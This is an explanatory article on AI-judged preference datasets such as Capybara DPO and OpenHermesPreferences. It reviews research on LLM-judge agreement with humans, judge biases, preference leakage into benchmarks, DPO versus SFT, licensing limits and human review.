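Capybara DPO contains conversations with several turns, whereas most preference datasets of the time used a single user message as each prompt. Argilla took the conversations from Capybara, an existing instruction dataset, and used distilabel to generate competing responses to the user's last message with open 7B models. GPT-4 Turbo then rated the responses. A model trained on the resulting pairs learns which response is better given the preceding conversation.

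Argilla released the dataset with a model, again trained from OpenHermes 2.5 and described in *CapybaraHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B*. MT-Bench pairs each question with a follow-up, so it can be used to test whether multi-turn data helps. After training, the average score stayed at about 8.25 for the first answer and rose from 7.29 to 7.56 for the second.

This fits what Argilla hoped for, but the model trained on a mix of about 7,000 pairs from Capybara, Orca and UltraFeedback. There is no second model trained on the same mix without Capybara, so the improvement could have come from any of the three datasets. The model's Nous average was 54.16, nearly the same as with the Orca pairs alone.

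Hugging Face, Argilla and the South Korean university KAIST also used the Capybara pairs to train a much larger model, Zephyr 141B. They used odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a penalty for the rejected response to the SFT loss. ORPO needs no reference model and no separate SFT stage, so the base model had to learn both how to hold a conversation and which responses to prefer from the same few thousand examples.

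### OpenHermesPreferences and PairRM

Argilla and Hugging Face used PairRM, a much smaller model than GPT-4, as the judge for OpenHermesPreferences. GPT-4 was practical for judging thousands of prompts but would have been expensive for a million. OpenHermesPreferences was announced on Hugging Face as the largest open AI feedback dataset.

The prompts came from OpenHermes 2.5, the instruction dataset used to train the chat model of the same name, and each already had one response. Hugging Face generated a second with Mixtral, using the llm-swarm tool. Argilla generated a third with Hermes-2-Yi-34B, using distilabel. PairRM then ranked the three responses, and developers can binarise the rankings. The announcement included no benchmark results for a model trained on the dataset.

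PairRM takes an instruction and two responses and estimates which response is better. According to a copy of its model card on AlphaNeural, it has 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on human preference annotations. Its developers, from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, write that its performance approaches GPT-4's. Ranking three responses takes three comparisons, so a million prompts need about three million. A model of this size can make them on ordinary GPUs without a per-call charge. Its weights also stay fixed, unlike a hosted judge's.

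The main drawback of PairRM is that it writes no critique, so nobody can check its choice against its reasons, which is how Argilla discovered the faulty scores in UltraFeedback. It also gives no separate ratings for truthfulness or helpfulness. Because it compares responses instead of rating them on an absolute scale, it picks a winner even if all three are bad, and it can't support a filter like the one for the Orca pairs, which required a score of at least 8. A model this small also has far less knowledge for recognising false statements.

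For some experiments, these losses matter little. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compared UltraFeedback's pairs with new pairs written by the model being trained. It used PairRM both to judge the new responses and to relabel the old pairs, so that a change of judge could not explain any difference in the results.

### Later use of the datasets

Researchers still train on these datasets, often in the combined form of Labonne's ORPO mix. This has about 40,000 pairs, drawn largely from Argilla's versions of UltraFeedback, Orca and Capybara. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, compared it with UltraFeedback and three other preference datasets. They trained eight models on each with DPO and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks. Four of the models show the range of results:

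| Model | Before DPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO mix | UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.09 | 51.39 | 52.09 | 56.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.55 | 58.39 | 58.52 | 62.05 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.61 | 49.55 | 45.69 | 52.04 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 34.04 | 35.13 | 34.05 | 36.57 |

UltraFeedback improved all eight models, usually by one to three points. The ORPO mix was better for mathematics, which makes up 29% of its prompts, and raised Llama's GSM8K score from 76.2 to 82.0. But it left SmolLM2 unchanged and made SmolLM3 worse.

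Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels with a separate reward model, which agreed with only 70–80% of them in either dataset. Disagreement doesn't always mean a label is wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too and some pairs contain two nearly identical responses. The researchers used the reward model to help select 190,000 pairs from all five sources for their own dataset, UltraMix. They kept only pairs in which the reward model also prefers the chosen response, and filtered further by prompt quality and task type. UltraMix gave the best average for every model. It is several times larger than UltraFeedback or the ORPO mix, which probably explains part of its lead over them, but it also beat TuluDPO, the best of the five existing datasets, with 30% fewer pairs.

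Other researchers keep the existing responses but use a different judge. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) takes 15,053 prompts from UltraFeedback, forms every possible pair of responses to each, and has DeepSeek-V4-Flash choose the better response in each pair. This produces 89,625 labelled pairs, about six per prompt. *PLC-DPO* (2026) keeps the labels from Zephyr's version but swaps up to 30% of them to test a training method designed for unreliable preferences. It also tests the method on the ORPO mix.

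Users can lose track of where the labels came from as these datasets pass from one project to another. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026) trained a 7B model on 11,000 pairs from Argilla's cleaned UltraFeedback. They chose the dataset partly for its "high-quality, human-labeled preference data", although GPT-4 generated the ratings behind its pairs.

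## Objections to training on AI-judged preferences

Researchers have questioned three premises behind training on AI-judged preferences: that the judge's ratings track what people want, that the labels add something the stronger model's own text lacks, and that the gains developers report are real. Most of their evidence concerns AI feedback in general or UltraFeedback, which Argilla repaired but didn't build with distilabel. Only a handful of results concern datasets Argilla made with the library.

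### Agreement with people

In their UltraFeedback paper, Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgement against that of three students, who compared 400 pairs of responses and could call a tie. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another. It matched their majority verdict 68.6% of the time.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer judges on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. People had compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, again with ties allowed. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of human verdicts. Always giving the most common human verdict would have scored 66.0%, and none of the other eleven judges beat that.

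Ties explain much of this poor performance. People saw no difference in safety in 94.6% of the pairs and no difference in truthfulness in 72.4%, but the judges still picked winners. A judge that does this adds labels to pairs that people consider equal, and those labels are mostly noise unless the judge's picks follow a pattern. The study is a limited test of judges because only one person labelled each pair, so it is unknown how often a second person would have disagreed, and because the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

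Agreement is higher on narrower questions. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an LLM judge decided whether 90 responses broke a specific rule. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. But in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), most models closely followed the human majority on ethical questions while basing their answers on different moral grounds than people did, so their agreement may not carry over to unfamiliar cases.

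Human labels need a lot of work too. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues measured how well annotators of Nvidia's preference dataset agreed on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose from 0.465 in the first attempt to 0.791 after the team clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and discarded about half of all annotations. Reward models trained on human preferences also don't always beat an LLM judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that strong LLM judges generalise better to unfamiliar inputs.

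Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data as low in noise and high in bias. DPO tolerates scattered errors much better than consistent ones, so the pattern of a judge's mistakes is more informative than its overall agreement rate.

### Consistent biases

The judges in PRIMEAPE saw each pair of responses in both orders. They chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of cases, and whichever came second in 4.2%. Most of these cases came from weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost no position bias and kept about 87% of their verdicts after the swap. Shuffling the responses, as Argilla did for the Orca pairs, makes the errors from position bias random instead of systematic.

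Shuffling doesn't correct for length. On overall quality, AI judges and people chose the longer response equally often when the two were similar in length. When one response was at least twice as long, AI judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Long responses also differ in content, so length may not be the whole cause. A developer can still limit the effect by removing pairs with very unequal lengths.

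Judges also tend to favour text from their own family of models. Mikhailov and colleagues found this in nine of twelve combinations of judge and writer, with an excess of 5 to 11 points. To separate bias from real quality, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only pairs whose quality scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. It measured how often each of 20 models chose its own response, then subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that excluded that model's responses. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased. Having the judge compare responses on separate dimensions of quality reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. However, the quality scores came from two other LLM judges, so any preference those two share would distort the measurement.

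This bias could have affected Argilla's distilabel dataset of Orca pairs, in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred an OpenAI model's response to Llama 2's far more often than the reverse. The OpenAI models were generally stronger, so most of those judgments are probably right, but some may reflect a preference for a familiar style.

Using several judges has limited benefit because they share errors. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE agreed with each other more than with people. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

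Reading the judge's reasons catches only some mistakes. In Argilla's 2+2 example, the helpfulness ratings contradicted the rationales, which favoured "4". The same output contained a second set of explanations, in which "4" scored 3 and the other response scored 1. The judge had written its ratings before its reasons, so the reasons couldn't inform the ratings. A single sample can't show how often such errors occur, but reading the reasons does expose them.

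Errors of judgement are harder to detect than recording errors. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the judges' rationales without the responses and asked which verdict each rationale supported. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human label from only 2%. Argilla found UltraFeedback's faulty scores by comparing them with the critiques. This method therefore works when a score was recorded incorrectly, but not when the judge's critique supports its wrong score.

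Asking a judge to rate responses rather than rank them can also change the label. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared separate ratings of two responses with a direct ranking of the same two, and the results disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both people and models. Developers who binarise ratings may therefore get different preference pairs than if they had asked the same judge to rank the responses directly.

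### Several values in one label

Suppose a user asks how to combine two cleaning products. One response gives full instructions, and the other refuses because the mixture releases a toxic gas. A judge of instruction-following would prefer the first response and a judge of safety the second, but a preference pair can mark only one response as preferred.

*Helpful or Safe?* looked for conflict between helpfulness and safety in 500 random UltraFeedback pairs by rescoring them with reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the dataset's labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. One trained on safety data matched only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The paper interprets the labels as one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal measure of quality.

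The evidence for an active conflict is weak. Agreement was 45.2%, or 226 of 500 pairs, while chance would give about 250. The difference is statistically significant, but it fits labels that are nearly unrelated to safety better than labels that oppose it. Many UltraFeedback prompts are ordinary questions to which both responses are probably harmless, so the safety scorer's choice between them may mean little. All three scorers are also models used in place of human judges.

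Binarisation is only part of the cause. None of UltraFeedback's four aspect ratings covers safety, so keeping the ratings separate wouldn't recover the missing information. distilabel's version of the task doesn't rate safety either, so a developer who cares about it has to add another judging step and decide what to do when the two judges disagree.

Human preferences also have this problem, and sometimes it is worse. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on various preference datasets. Training on UltraFeedback barely changed the model's average score on two safety tests, from 91.8 to 91.9. Training on votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, lowered it to 67.3 with the 2023 data and 58.1 with the 2024 data.

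### What preference labels add to SFT

A developer who can use GPT-4 to judge responses can also use it to write them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) compares the two uses on the same prompts. One group of models was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. A second group was trained only with SFT, on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts.

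The preferences usually raised the first group's AlpacaEval scores by more than ten points. But the second group did as well or better with every base model, even though the evaluation favoured the first, because GPT-4 judged the test responses with the same prompt it had used to label the training pairs. When GPT-4 also wrote the responses for the initial SFT, its preferences added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a weaker model to write the SFT data than to judge the preferences. Zephyr and Notus were trained this way, with SFT data from GPT-3.5 and preference labels from GPT-4.

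Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model. If the student's own responses rank around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th, a judge comparing the student's responses can only choose among mediocre ones, so the student improves more by copying the teacher. Training on preferences can work better than copying if some of the responses being compared are better than the teacher's usual work, so Sharma and colleagues don't dismiss AI feedback altogether.

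Ivison and colleagues got more favourable results. They trained Tülu 2 with DPO on 14 datasets, including two that Argilla made with distilabel, and averaged scores over six categories of tests.

| Preference data | Pairs | Source of labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, mean of aspect ratings | 60,908 | GPT-4 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | GPT-4 | 60.3 |
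| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | People | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | People | 58.0 |
| Capybara DPO | 7,563 | GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 |
| Orca DPO pairs, Argilla's version | 12,859 | GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 |

UltraFeedback outperformed all the other datasets, including the human ones. The distilabel datasets added only 0.4 points each. Their small size is one reason, since subsets of UltraFeedback with 10,000 prompts added only 0.5 to 1.3 points. The higher score for averaged aspect ratings supports Argilla's decision to use them. However, Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with no further training, not with SFT on strong responses to the same prompts, so their experiment doesn't resolve Sharma's objection. Argilla's published comparisons lack this control too.

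Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, came closer to testing it. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. When they kept the best response as the chosen one, changing the rejected response from the worst to the second-best lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.5 to 33.6. When they kept the worst response as the rejected one, changing the chosen response from the best to the second-worst lowered the score from 36.5 to 25.8. The model had scored 12.7 before DPO.

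Their mathematics helps explain the asymmetry. If chosen responses come from a distribution π⁺ and rejected ones independently from π⁻, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [ π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x) ]^(1/β)

where π₀ is again the reference model and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model itself. Then π₀ and π⁻ cancel and the result is π⁺, the distribution that SFT on the chosen responses also aims for. Developers normally use a much smaller β, but Pan and colleagues derive a similar approximation for small β when the rejected responses come from the model in training.

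They also tested this prediction. DPO with fixed chosen responses and newly generated rejected ones scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, while SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8. Most of the gain came from the chosen responses. But the reward model had picked those responses, so SFT also benefited from its judgement. A developer could likewise use a judge in distilabel to select good responses for SFT, without creating preference pairs.

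Ivison and colleagues found a contrary result when they divided UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the responses. Training on pairs from the strongest models gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weakest. They infer that GPT-4's choices between responses matter more than the quality of the models that wrote them. However, the two teams used different base models, and Pan's largest effects were on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of Ivison's 11 benchmarks. Preference labels seem most useful when a developer has only middling responses. When there is plenty of text from a stronger model, SFT is simpler and should at least be the baseline.

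### Benchmarks with a related judge

GPT-4 judges both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and GPT-4 models also labelled UltraFeedback, the Orca pairs and Capybara DPO. A model trained on these datasets may score well on the two benchmarks because it has learned GPT-4's preferences.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of the base models Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They compared these "students" in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with each of the three large models as judge.

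For two large models i and j, their preference leakage score is

½ [ (Wᵢᵢ − Aᵢ) / Aᵢ + (Wⱼⱼ − Aⱼ) / Aⱼ ]

Wᵢᵢ is the win rate of i's student when i is the judge, and Aᵢ is that student's average win rate under the two judges. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other teacher, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, but those two judges may still share a bias, because the score measures only the difference between them. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small trained classifier identified the student 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

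These figures are for SFT, where students copy whole responses. Li and colleagues also tested a setup closer to preference training. They applied SFT to a Mistral model using human-written data, then trained it with DPO on pairs of existing responses that GPT-4o or Gemini had labelled. The score fell to 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47% for evenly matched students. At least in this single comparison, leakage through preference labels is real but fairly small.

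Using GPT-4 models both to label training data and to judge the trained models affects some of the results for Argilla's datasets more than others. Notus and Zephyr both trained on GPT-4's labels, so any advantage largely cancels in a comparison between them, but not in a comparison between Notus and Claude 2. The evidence for the Orca pairs is safer because it came from multiple-choice tests and GSM8K, which have known answers. The improvement from Capybara DPO was on MT-Bench, and GPT-4 models both labelled the dataset and scored the benchmark.

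Benchmarks with fixed answers or automatic checks show smaller gains. With UltraFeedback, Tülu 2 improved by 8.6 points on instruction-following, where GPT-4 judges two of the three tests, but by only 3.1 on reasoning and not at all on factual knowledge. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, DPO on a second dataset, Open Assistant 2, raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 20.9, while IFEval, which a program scores, fell from 74.3 to 72.3. A model's score on a judged benchmark can therefore rise while it gets worse at following exact instructions, though this doesn't prove that the AlpacaEval gain is false, because the tests measure different abilities.

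### Limits on the use of model outputs

Some developers may not be free to use the data. Wang and colleagues point out that several providers' terms forbid customers to use model outputs to develop competing models. They name UltraFeedback and Argilla's Capybara DPO among the datasets that pose a legal risk for companies training their own models. The datasets' publishers, not OpenAI, granted their open licences (MIT for UltraFeedback and Apache 2.0 for Capybara DPO). distilabel's Apache licence covers only the software. Providers can change their terms, so a company needs to check the current ones.

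HelpSteer2 avoids the problem at considerable expense. Wang and colleagues kept only the users' side of ShareGPT conversations, took most responses from Nvidia's own models and had about 1,000 people rate them, with at least three rating each response. The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and its licence allows commercial use. A distilabel user can more cheaply replace a commercial judge with an open model, though that model's licence may have its own conditions.

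### Human review and checkable rewards

Argilla first addressed imperfect AI feedback by sending it to people to correct. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. At those prices, labelling 60,000 pairs would cost at least $60,000 with people and under $600 with an AI judge.

Reviewing a sample takes much less work than reviewing every pair. If people check 400 random pairs and disagree with the judge on 30%, the rate for the whole dataset is probably within about five points of that. Reviewers should choose a response before they see the judge's rationale, because judges give coherent rationales even for wrong verdicts. A sample can also reveal a pattern, such as a preference for long answers, which the developer can then correct throughout the dataset.

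Another option, sometimes called hybrid preferences, is to send only difficult pairs to people. According to Lambert, research with broader tests favours this mixture, with a model labelling most of the data. In distilabel, a developer could have two judges rate every pair and send the pairs they disagree on to Argilla for people to label. This would miss pairs on which both judges make the same mistake, so people should also label some random pairs.

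When a program can check the responses, the developer doesn't need an AI judge. A pipeline can run code, compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or count the words in a summary, then pair a response that passes with one that fails. A response that passes may still be poor in other respects, but the reason for its label is clear.

Rubrics extend this idea to prompts without a single right answer. In Lambert's example, the prompt requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and a response that conveys "a sense of intrigue and mystery". Training with rubric scores as rewards has improved models' scientific reasoning and factuality. A model still has to apply most of the criteria. Specific criteria, such as the number of artifacts, leave much less room for its preferences than an overall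 rating does, but the criterion about intrigue leaves nearly as much.
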